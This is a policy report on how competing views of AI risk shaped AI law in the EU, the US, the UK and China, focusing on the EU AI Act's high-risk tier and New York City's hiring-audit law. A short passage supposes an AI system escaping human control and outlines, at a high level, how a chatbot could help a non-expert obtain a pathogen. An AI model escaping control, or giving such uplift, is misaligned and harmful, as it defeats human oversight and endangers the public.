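# How Competing Pictures of AI Risk Became Specific Legal Duties in the EU, the US, the UK and China

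## Pictures of AI risk and the parts of a legal duty

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation consists of the laws, agency rules and official standards that govern how companies and public bodies build, sell and use AI systems. Most of it dates from the 2020s. The European Union adopted a general AI Act in 2024, while China has issued a series of narrower rules and the United Kingdom has mostly left AI to its existing regulators. In the United States, the states have done much of the legislating. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, and almost 150 became law, according to a count cited in *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026).

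AI laws can have little in common. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 dealt with bias in automated decisions, such as those about jobs and loans. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, deals with catastrophes from the most powerful models. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that the press described both as landmark AI legislation. The two legislatures had different pictures of risk, meaning broad accounts of what is dangerous about AI, who gets hurt and who is responsible. Four such pictures underlie most of the AI rules in the EU, the US, the UK and China.

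### Four pictures of risk

**Discrimination.** The people at risk are job applicants, borrowers, patients and defendants whom a system scores badly because of race, sex or another protected trait. The harm usually starts when a developer trains a system on records that leave out a group or reflect old prejudices. An employer, lender or court then acts on the system's scores. The standard example is COMPAS, a tool US judges have used for years to assess defendants at sentencing. Civil rights groups and many academic critics of the AI industry hold this picture of AI risk, and legislators in the EU, Colorado, Illinois and New York City have passed laws based on it.

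**Deception and disorder.** This picture of AI risk concerns generated text, images and voices that pass for real. Some victims are identifiable, such as a woman whose face appears in fake pornography. The harm also extends to voters and anyone who relies on recordings as evidence, because a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake once people know that fakes are common. More than half of US states ban deceptive AI-generated campaign media or require disclaimers on it, and nearly all prohibit intimate deepfakes made without consent. Chinese regulators put more weight on disorder and treat content that might upset political or social stability as a harm in itself.

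**Catastrophe from frontier models.** In this picture, frontier models, the most capable of their time, could hurt almost anyone. A terrorist might use one to design a pathogen, or a system might escape human control. The best-known expression of this picture is a one-sentence statement from May 2023, in which leading AI scientists and company heads ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) quotes the statement. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public debates risk, recounts how the subject reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament in 2023. The UK government hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, and California and New York passed laws on the subject in 2025.

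In the **sovereignty** picture, the injured party is a state. In one version, adversaries develop AI faster than the United States and gain a military or economic lead. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) includes this in its table of harms. In the other version, a country's companies and army depend on foreign chips and models, and the country can lose access to them or have to make concessions to keep it. National security officials in Washington and Beijing think this way, and European governments worry mainly about dependence.

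### From a picture to a threat model

A picture of risk is too broad to write a rule from. A legislator needs a threat model, which is a specific chain of events leading from a system or a person to a harm. "AI could cause a catastrophe" is a picture of risk. In a threat model, someone with no laboratory training might ask a chatbot how to start a pandemic, learn from it which suppliers of synthetic DNA are unlikely to screen orders, pay a contract laboratory to do the difficult work, and release the resulting pathogen. Emily Soice and colleagues at MIT described most of this chain in 2023, after non-scientist students had spent an hour with chatbots.

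Writing out the chain of steps makes it easier to see where a law could interrupt it. A rule could bind the model's developer, the DNA supplier or the laboratory. Guha and colleagues lean towards binding the supplier and the laboratory, partly because they found that Wikipedia offered pointers much like those the chatbots gave. Their comparison used 2023 models, so it is poor evidence of how much help a model gives in 2026. But suppliers and laboratories are still part of the chain, and a rule that binds only developers places no duty on them.

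### The parts of an instrument and the four questions of fit

A legal instrument, such as a label, an audit or a reporting requirement, has four parts. The trigger is the condition that brings a system or a company under the law. The duty-holder is whoever must act, the duty is what they must do, and the sanction is what happens if they fail.

Take a city's hygiene rule for restaurants. The threat model is short: bacteria multiply in badly stored food and customers fall ill. Selling prepared food to the public is the trigger. The duty-holder is the operator, who must keep food at safe temperatures and let inspectors in, and the sanction is a fine or closure. The rule's fit, meaning how well it answers the threat model, depends on four questions:

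1. Does the trigger catch the dangerous systems (here, kitchens) and few others?
2. Can the duty-holder prevent the harm?
3. Does the duty apply in time?
4. Is there evidence that it reduces the harm?

Selling food to the public is a good trigger because nearly every kitchen that could poison a stranger does it. The trigger also catches many spotless kitchens, but this matters little as long as compliance is cheap. The operator can prevent most of the harm by controlling the fridge and the handwashing, though not the harm from lettuce that arrives contaminated.

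Another advantage is that the duty applies before anyone is harmed, just as food safety rules apply before the first meal is served. Curl and Rozenshtein think prevention is most valuable when the harm can't be reversed, and they add that the speed of the harm matters. A deepfake in the last days of an election campaign leaves no time for a remedy, whereas a biased lending system does its damage slowly enough for a regulator to step in. But legislators who act early have to predict the harm, which is easy with spoiled food and hard with a technology that has as many uses as AI.

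The weak part is the evidence that a rule prevents harm. Guha and colleagues cite research by Daniel Ho, one of the coauthors, on how reliably inspectors apply health codes. Inspectors who observed identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time about whether to cite a major violation. In a randomized trial, training and peer review made them more accurate and more consistent. These results concern inspections. Testing whether the rule prevents illness would require comparing sickness rates under stricter and looser enforcement. AI rules can have the same gap in evidence, because the audits and reports that companies file are much easier to count than the harms prevented.

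### How the choice of instrument shapes the problem

The four questions assume that lawmakers identify a harm and then choose a legal instrument to address it. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, argues that the choice of instrument also shapes how they understand the harm. Lawmakers in the US and the EU have converged on risk regulation, which tries to measure and reduce dangers in advance while largely accepting that people will use the technology. Kaminski explains in a shorter Lawfare piece, *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, that AI harms tend to be systemic and hard to trace to a cause, and that many still lie in the future. Risk regulation is attractive because ordinary lawsuits deal poorly with such harms.

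But the tools of risk regulation come with what Kaminski calls "policy baggage". Risk analysis looks at effects across a population, so a modest benefit to many people can obscure a grave injury to a few. Calling a harm a risk also suggests that it is something people accept for the sake of a gain, rather than a danger they avoid. Regulators who think in terms of risk usually try to fix a technology and seldom ask whether anyone should be using it. They handle countable harms better than injuries to dignity or autonomy. Their schemes often don't compensate the people who are hurt, and with fewer lawsuits, regulators learn less about what is going wrong.

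The political choices behind a number can also be easy to miss. When US regulators had to turn animal studies of carcinogens into judgments about people, they chose a conversion factor of one hundred, based more on intuition than on science. Curl and Rozenshtein note that researchers likewise have at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness in AI, many of them mutually exclusive. A developer who must test a system for fairness has to pick one, and that choice is partly political.

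Two AI laws can both require an "impact assessment" and mean different things by it, because impact assessments can serve quite different purposes. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act, an impact assessment is a public document that lets citizens argue about a project before it starts. Under the EU's data protection law, a company prepares the assessment and answers to a regulator for it. In guidance from the US standards agency NIST, it is a management exercise that no outsider has to see.

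Kaminski still thinks risk regulation may be a "good-enough fit" and concedes that US tort law would miss many AI harms anyway. Some of the baggage also comes from the lighter forms of risk regulation. The stricter US rules for medicines and nuclear reactors ban a product until regulators judge it safe enough.

Guha and colleagues worry more that complying with a rule may do little to reduce the harm that prompted it, a problem they call mismatch. In their title, they liken this to the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue what people want. They also describe value conflicts, in which one aim of regulation defeats another. For instance, US federal agencies must by law keep the personal data they collect to a minimum. When an executive order required them to check their work for racial disparities, 21 of 25 agencies reported that data problems got in the way.

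The article examines four instruments that dominate American proposals:

| Instrument | What a company must do | Before release? | A main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Give the public information about a system | No | Some of the information may be impossible to produce, such as a reliable account of why a model gave an answer |
| Registration | Give a regulator information about certain systems | Yes | The criteria for registering may not track risk |
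| Licensing | Meet set criteria before it develops or deploys certain systems | Yes | A regulator needs staff and agreed standards first |
| Auditing | Have an auditor verify that a system meets a rule or standard | No | Auditors may depend on the companies they audit |

Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief drawn from the article, adds that licensing could burden smaller developers most and leave the market to a few rich companies. Randomized trials of auditing in another field found that environmental auditors reported more truthfully when the government paid them than when the audited company did.

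The labels in the table overlap. If an agency publishes what companies register, registration becomes disclosure, and if officials must review an audit before a system's release, the audit works like a license. A law's trigger and duty are therefore a better guide to what it does than its name. Guha and colleagues wrote mostly about proposals and whether agencies could carry them out, so their work leaves open how the rules that legislatures later adopted have performed.

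Together, the two articles suggest that a rule can seem to fit a harm perfectly because the instrument has redefined the harm as whatever the rule measures. An audit that compares hiring rates between groups, for example, will seem to fit "discrimination" very well if discrimination has come to mean a difference in hiring rates. Taking the threat model from the original worry before looking at the instrument avoids this mistake.

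### The rival explanation: legislators use the tools they have

Perhaps pictures of risk influenced the choice of legal instruments less than the account above implies. Lawmakers are busy, and they know some kinds of law better than others. Kaminski borrows the term "natural transplants" from the legal scholars Vanessa Casado Pérez and Yael Lifshitz to describe rules that officials carry over from one domestic field to another because they already know them. For example, lawyers model rights in wind on rights in oil and gas.

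AI law has many possible precedents. The draft EU AI Act, with its tiers of risk, took much of its structure from product safety law. NIST based its AI framework on its earlier one for cybersecurity, and a bill in Washington State drew on environmental review. If precedent determined the form of the law, the EU would have ended up with something like product regulation whatever it had feared from AI.

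If pictures of AI risk drive the choice of legal instrument, a government should use different instruments for different worries. If habit drives it, a government should use the same instrument whatever the worry, and two governments with the same worry should still choose different ones. The spread of impact assessments looks like the result of habit. Thresholds based on training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, look more purpose-built, although export controls had long graded computers by their speed. Very likely, the picture determines what a legislature regulates, and existing law supplies much of the method.

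### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Many critics believe that different pictures of AI risk compete for attention. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI poses risks today, and others have added that the distraction suits technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

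Each participant in a treatment group read five headlines with short lead texts. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

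The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both the first and third studies. They did not reliably lower concern about immediate harms. The first study found a small rise in ratings of AI's capability to cause them. The second found one sign that the headlines distracted participants from immediate harms. Ratings of the impact of those harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third study did not find this effect, and its participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

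Other survey work suggests that nearer harms concern the public more. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and report that concern rises when the messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. They come from organizations that want to mobilize the public, so they have a stake in which message works.

The distraction hypothesis therefore looks weak for the public, but that finding may not apply to legislatures. A survey respondent can rate every danger highly, whereas a legislature has a limited number of hearings, drafters and votes, so a bill on one subject can displace another. Reading five headlines is also very different from months of lobbying. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* surveyed officials directly in 2022 and 2023, but officials' attitudes don't establish what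 laws will pass. The state bills of 2025 are more direct evidence. They covered deepfakes, biased decisions and rogue AI in the same year, so legislatures can evidently work on several pictures at once, though nobody knows what they would have passed if the talk of extinction had never started.

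## The EU's high-risk tier for AI that may discriminate

The European Union's main legal response to discrimination by AI is the high-risk tier of its AI Act, a set of duties for systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a university place or a welfare payment. The tier addresses a concern raised by experts on ethics and fundamental rights, using a legal method taken from the EU's rules for toys, lifts and medical devices. Many of the arguments about the tier are over whether that method is suited to dealing with discrimination.

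### From ethics guidelines to product law

In 2018 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, appointed 52 experts to advise it on AI. They published their *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. Starting from the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, they derived seven requirements, including human oversight, transparency, and "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness". The guidelines came with a voluntary checklist for developers. Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that most regulatory efforts around the world have consisted of guidelines and recommendations like these, while the EU went on to adopt binding rules.

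The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 proposed such rules only for high-risk AI. An application would count as high-risk if it was used in a risky sector, such as healthcare, and the particular use could cause significant harm. Software that schedules hospital appointments would normally meet only the first condition. But the Commission wanted AI used in hiring to count as high-risk in every sector, because hiring is important to equality at work.

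The legislative proposal of April 2021 replaced the sector test with a list of uses and put the requirements inside product-safety law. Habit partly explains this, as Kaminski's account of rules carried over from familiar fields would predict, and the EU's treaties probably do too. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114, which lets the EU harmonise rules for its single market by majority vote, so no single government can block them. New anti-discrimination law generally needs the agreement of every member state, and an equal treatment directive that the Commission proposed in 2008 had still not been adopted in 2021.

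### How EU product-safety law works

Since the 1980s, EU legislators have written the essential requirements for many products in general terms, for example that a toy must not endanger a child's health, and left the technical detail to European standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC. A standard from these bodies becomes a harmonised standard once the Commission has accepted it and published a reference to it. A manufacturer that follows it has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume the product meets the law unless they find otherwise.

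Before selling a product, the manufacturer has to show that it meets the requirements, a step called conformity assessment. Manufacturers of many ordinary products carry out the assessment themselves, while makers of riskier ones need an independent testing organisation, known as a notified body. The manufacturer then signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the product and can sell it in every EU country. National market surveillance authorities check goods already on sale and can order recalls.

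The system suits hazards that a laboratory can measure. A toy standard can limit how much lead escapes from paint, for example, and two competent laboratories should get about the same result. But the system can fail even with measurable hazards. A German notified body had certified PIP, a French company that was filling breast implants with industrial silicone, and French inspectors discovered the fraud only in 2010.

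### The tiers of the AI Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sorts AI systems by how much danger their use poses:

| Tier | Examples | Consequence | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring; reading employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons | Nobody may sell or use the system | February 2025 |
| High-risk | CV screening, credit scoring, exam marking | Duties before sale and during use | December 2027 or August 2028 |
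| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | People must be able to learn that AI is involved | August 2026 |
| Everything else | Spell checkers, spam filters | Almost no duties | – |

The tiers can overlap. For example, both transparency and high-risk duties apply to a chatbot that interviews job applicants. In 2026 legislators added bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or depicts child abuse. The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models, including those that pose systemic risk.

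### How a system becomes high-risk

A system can enter the high-risk tier by two routes. The first, which mostly concerns physical injury, is through Annex I, a list of existing product laws. The system must be a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must need a third-party conformity assessment. An AI system that stops lift doors from closing on a passenger would plausibly qualify. A system that only shortens waiting times would not qualify if a fault in it couldn't hurt anyone.

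Discrimination comes in through the second route, Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- courts and elections

Being used in one of these areas doesn't by itself make an AI system high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the specific uses listed under each area are exhaustive, though the Commission can amend the list under set conditions and must review it every year.

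A system's classification depends on its "intended purpose", as the provider (the company that develops it) describes it in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This gives the provider a lot of influence over the classification, and the European Commission tries to limit that influence. A provider can't avoid high-risk classification by excluding hiring in its terms of service if its sales material shows recruiters using the product. A general-purpose system that the provider presents as suitable for nearly anything also counts as intended for high-risk uses, particularly where those uses are foreseeable. Promising that a human will make the final decision doesn't take a system off the high-risk list either.

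Article 6(3) then offers a way out. A listed system escapes the tier if it does one of four things:

1. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate files.
2. It improves work that a human has already finished.
3. It detects patterns in past human decisions without replacing them.
4. It prepares material for an assessment that someone else will make.

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like their performance, health or reliability.

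Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. They must write down their reasoning before release and register the system in an EU database. The Commission wanted to abolish this registration in 2026, but Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) refused and only simplified the form, according to the law firm Cooley. The database gives authorities a list of companies that have claimed the exemption, which would otherwise be very hard to compile. Authorities can fine a provider if they find that it misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

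### A CV-screening tool from design to use

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads CVs, compares them with a job description and scores every applicant from 0 to 100. A supermarket chain buys it to choose whom to interview.

Annex III lists the filtering of job applications and the evaluation of candidates, so it covers the tool. None of the four exemptions applies, because the score influences who gets an interview, and scoring people on their likely performance is profiling anyway. Splitting the product into a CV reader and a separate ranking module wouldn't help, because the European Commission would assess the combination as one system. If the company sold only the CV reader, to put applications into a searchable database, it could claim the exemption for narrow procedural tasks. A tool that job seekers use to improve their own CVs is not on the list.

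The software company, as provider, has most of the duties. Article 10 of the Act, on data governance, requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The company must examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. If it trained the tool on ten years of the supermarket's hiring, and managers mostly promoted men during that time, the tool may have learned to favour CVs that resemble those men's. Deleting the applicant's sex from the file may not fix this, since employment gaps or the name of a sports club can also indicate it.

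Besides checking its data, the company must run a risk-management process, write technical documentation, tell customers how accurate the tool is, and design it to keep logs and let a person oversee and override it. The company also needs a quality management system covering its own procedures, and after release it must monitor the tool's performance and report serious incidents.

The company then carries out the CV tool's conformity assessment itself, checking its own quality system and documentation against the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that, among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessment body. The company signs the declaration, applies a digital CE mark and registers the product. No official sees the tool before it reaches the market. A company that breaks its obligations can be fined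 up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms.

The supermarket is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. It must follow the instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the system, monitor how it performs, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the system. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision and can complain to the market surveillance authority.

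Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. They must set out who will be affected, what harm could follow, who will supervise the system and how people can complain, and then notify the authority of the results. The duty covers only public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The supermarket would therefore not have to do the assessment for its CV tool, even if it had 50,000 employees, but a city council using the same tool would.

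The choice of duty-holder is a weak point. For private employers, the Act leaves the assessment of rights mostly to the vendor, which may never see the applicants, even though Parliament and the Council accept in the Omnibus that deployers' actions can cause bias. The vendor can test its model, but the supermarket writes the job description and decides whether the cut-off is 60 or 80. Either decision can exclude far more women than men even if the model is sound.

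### Does a list of uses catch the harmful systems?

When it proposed the Act, the Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. The German institute appliedAI tested this in 2023 by classifying 106 systems used in companies under the drafts then being negotiated. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not, and could not decide about the other 40%, so the high-risk share of its sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and product safety all had many unclear cases.

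Marc Hauer, Tobias Krafft and colleagues did a similar exercise with AI projects listed on a German government-backed platform. In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023), they found that the 2021 draft would regulate only about 30% of the projects at all, and they too couldn't determine the scope of some provisions. Neither sample was representative, and both studies predate the final exemption, so the percentages are poor guides to the law in force. The uncertainty about scope, however, has persisted. The Commission was supposed to publish its guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, but it released only a non-binding draft, on 19 May, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026). The part on Annex III alone is well over a hundred pages long.

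These studies measured how many systems the list covers, not whether it covers the harmful ones. The list's record on harmful systems looks mixed. It would probably cover a system like the Dutch tax authority's risk model for childcare benefit claims, which treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. It also covers targeted job advertisements, which have long worried critics of online advertising because people can't apply for jobs they never see.

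The high-risk list treats some uses that look similar differently. It covers life and health insurance but not car insurance. It also leaves out a private landlord's tenant-screening tool, unless the tool amounts to a credit check. The European Commission counts sole traders as natural persons, but the credit-scoring rule doesn't cover a system that scores a self-employed baker for a loan using only business data. An advertising system that shows better-paid vacancies mainly to men is high-risk. If job seekers run their own assistant and it ranks vacancies in the same skewed way, applicants lose the same opportunity, but the assistant isn't high-risk because the employer doesn't control it.

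The European Commission defends the narrow list as targeted and proportionate, since it spares most systems in the eight areas from the cost of compliance. A company can also check a list before it builds anything, which it can't easily do with a general ban on harmful AI. Karen Yeung and Nathalie Smuha, in *The European Union's AI Act: Beyond Motherhood and Apple Pie?*, doubt that fixed categories protect rights well, because how far a system interferes with someone's rights depends on the situation in which people use it. Both points seem right. The list covers the abuses that legislators knew about in 2021 fairly well, but it is slow to cover new kinds because the Commission must first notice them and then amend the annex.

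### Can a standard decide what is unfair?

Article 10 requires providers to look for bias but doesn't define how much is too much. In product law, a harmonised standard would set that limit. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) argued that much of the real rule-making would therefore happen in CEN and CENELEC. These are private bodies with little experience of fundamental rights, and companies can more easily afford to send people to their meetings than charities or trade unions can. Nearly all providers outside biometrics assess their own systems, so a system that met a vague or lenient standard could be sold without any outside check.

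An example shows why the number is hard to supply. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job that requires five years of unbroken full-time work, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women meet that requirement. A tool that applies it perfectly shortlists 50% of the men and 30% of the women. The tool makes no errors for either sex, so it passes a test of equal accuracy, but it fails a test of equal selection rates. To pass the second test, it would have to reject men who meet the requirement or shortlist women who don't.

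Under EU equality law, the outcome depends on whether the employer can justify the requirement as an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim, rather than on a choice between the two tests. An airline might well justify requiring recent flying experience from its pilots, whereas a supermarket would struggle to show that shelf-stacking requires five unbroken years of work. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), a review of the case law by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, found that European courts decide such cases in context and have set no consistent statistical threshold. A standard can specify how to calculate selection rates and error rates, but it can't establish in advance whether a particular employer needs a particular requirement.

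To work within this limit, Johann Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt have proposed that standards bodies prescribe minimum tests, documentation and public reporting, and leave the ethical judgment to the people affected by each system and those accountable to them. A vendor of CV-screening software would then publish selection rates for different groups instead of a certificate that its tool is fair. This would relieve standards bodies of a role they aren't suited for, but it works only if someone reads the reports and has the power to act on them.

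Supporters of the Act also reply that a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity with the AI Act only, so the supermarket remains liable under the EU's equality directives whatever mark the software carries. Lawsuits alone protect applicants poorly, because a rejected candidate rarely knows that a tool scored them badly, let alone how it scored everyone else. The Act requires providers to create records that could provide this information. Under the Omnibus, national bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can obtain those records through the market surveillance authority when they need them for their work.

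The high-risk rules therefore seem better suited to producing evidence of discrimination than to certifying its absence. That evidence is still useful, but employers, and perhaps judges, may mistake the CE mark for proof that a tool treats people fairly, which a self-assessment against a technical standard cannot establish.

### Sensitive data for detecting bias

Testers need to know which applicants belong to an ethnic minority to find out whether a tool disadvantages that group. EU data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation. US agencies faced a similar conflict when they checked their work for racial disparities.

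The 2024 Act eased the conflict only for providers of high-risk systems, by allowing them to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. In July 2026 the Omnibus, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved this permission into a new Article 4a and extended it to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models. Both the software company and the supermarket in the example can now use the permission without waiting for the high-risk duties to begin.

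A company may process the data only if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient. It must restrict access to the data, may not pass them to others and must delete them once it has corrected the bias. The Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be necessary, but the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that Parliament and the Council restored the stricter wording.

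Article 4a permits the wider group to test but doesn't require it, and an employer that has never asked applicants about ethnicity still has no ethnicity data to test with. If it starts asking, some applicants will reasonably wonder why, since the company promises to ignore their ethnicity.

### The Omnibus and the delay

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for the products in Annex I. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline.

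The official reason was that the standards were not ready. In 2023 the Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reports that by 10 July 2026 member states had approved one standard, on quality management, and those on risk management, logging and cybersecurity were out for public consultation. The standards on bias and data quality, which matter most for discrimination, had not reached that stage. Danish Standards expected their consultations to open in September.

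The European Parliament and Council argue that companies would have faced much higher costs than legislators intended, because there were no standards and many national authorities were not yet in place. In July 2025, more than 40 large European companies had asked for a two-year pause. This argument is strongest for small vendors, because a start-up with ten employees may need the standard to know what to test, while a large software company can hire lawyers to interpret "sufficiently representative".

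Opponents answer that the Act never made standards compulsory. A provider can show by other means that it has examined its data for bias, and the equality directives have forbidden discriminatory hiring for decades. In November 2025, over 120 civil society groups attacked the Commission's wider package of digital reforms as a historic rollback of rights. Companies also help write the standards, so delaying the rules until the standards are ready gives some companies a reason not to hurry.

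The Commission first proposed that the duties start some months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with a final deadline as a backstop. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, a change that A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) counts among the main compromises in the text. Companies can plan around a fixed date, and slow work on standards no longer postpones the law automatically.

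The delay may still have an effect after it ends, because it lets more systems qualify for an exemption. The Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. The cut-off was August 2026 and has moved with the new dates. If the software company sells its first copy of the CV tool in November 2027, it can go on selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements. Only systems intended for public authorities must comply even if their design stays the same, by August 2030. Vendors update software often, so many will lose the exemption soon, but it rewards those who leave an old and possibly biased design unchanged.

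The delay leaves job applicants without the Act's high-risk protections for at least 16 more months. Until the duties apply, nobody can measure whether they reduce discrimination. The case for waiting depends heavily on the bias standard, the document that providers of hiring tools most need. If it isn't ready by December 2027, those providers will have to comply without it, unless legislators postpone the duties again.

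## Bias audits and impact assessments in New York City and Colorado

New York City and Colorado both legislated against discrimination by automated hiring tools, but they gave companies very different duties. The city's Local Law 144 of 2021 makes employers publish an annual bias audit, a set of statistics on how often a tool favours each sex and racial group. These audits have been appearing since 2023. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 told companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to write impact assessments. These duties never took effect, because the legislature replaced the act in May 2026, weeks before it was due to start.

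### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Both laws draw on federal civil rights law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination in employment, and in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) the Supreme Court applied it to rules that look neutral. Duke Power required a high-school diploma or certain test scores for its better jobs. This shut out far more Black workers than white ones, and the company couldn't show that either requirement had much to do with the work. This effect is called disparate impact. A plaintiff doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate, which makes the doctrine easier to apply to decisions made by software. The employer can defend the practice as a business necessity, but it can still lose if it refused a less discriminatory alternative that would have worked as well.

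Federal agencies also needed a quick way to spot gaps worth investigating. In guidelines from 1978 they adopted the four-fifths rule, which compares each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group:

*impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group*

If an employer interviews 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, the selection rates are 30% and 20%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.20 ÷ 0.30 = 0.67. A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

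Small samples can produce a low ratio by chance. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, therefore add a significance test, following guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII. The test divides the gap between the two rates by its standard error and looks for a result of at least 1.96. For the 200 applicants above:

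*z = (0.30 − 0.20) ÷ √(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 1.63*

Here 0.25 is the selection rate of the two groups combined. The result is below 1.96, so chance could explain the gap. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women and the same two rates, z is about 5.2, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

A low impact ratio is only grounds for an inquiry. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EEOC has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". Federal inquiries have become less likely since April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but workers can still sue.

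### What Local Law 144 requires

Rejected applicants rarely know that software scored them, so New York City passed a law requiring employers to disclose the tool and its results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection set out the details in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) and began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

The law covers tools that use machine learning or similar statistical methods to score, rank or classify people, but only if they "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The department defined that phrase narrowly, so it applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

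Suppose two firms buy the same CV-scoring software. One gives the score a weight of 40%, and experience and an interview 30% each. It needs an audit because the score outweighs each of the other factors. The second firm doesn't need one, because it weights the score at 30% and the other two factors at 35% each.

A covered employer needs an annual audit from someone who didn't help build or sell the tool and has no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The city keeps no list of approved auditors. In practice, the employer or the vendor chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that made environmental auditors less truthful.

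The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. If the tool gives numerical scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must then post a summary on the careers page of its website, with the number of applicants, the rates and ratios for each group, the source of the data, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown.

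Employers must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice, stating which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. A general notice on the employer's website is enough. Employers don't have to offer an alternative process, but if they do, the notice must include instructions for requesting it.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, and the department confirms in its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that the law requires no specific action whatever an audit finds, although other discrimination law still applies. One example in the department's rule is a hypothetical tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". The ratio for women is 0.82, which looks acceptable. But only 25% of Asian women score above the median, against 75% of Hispanic men, for a ratio of 0.33. That figure is unreliable because the groups have just 12 and 16 members.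 Even with 1,000 people in each group and the same ratio, an employer could post the table and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144.

### What employers posted

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for audits and notices from 391 employers in the autumn of 2023. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The sample leaned towards professional jobs because the researchers drew most of it from employers that hire Cornell graduates.

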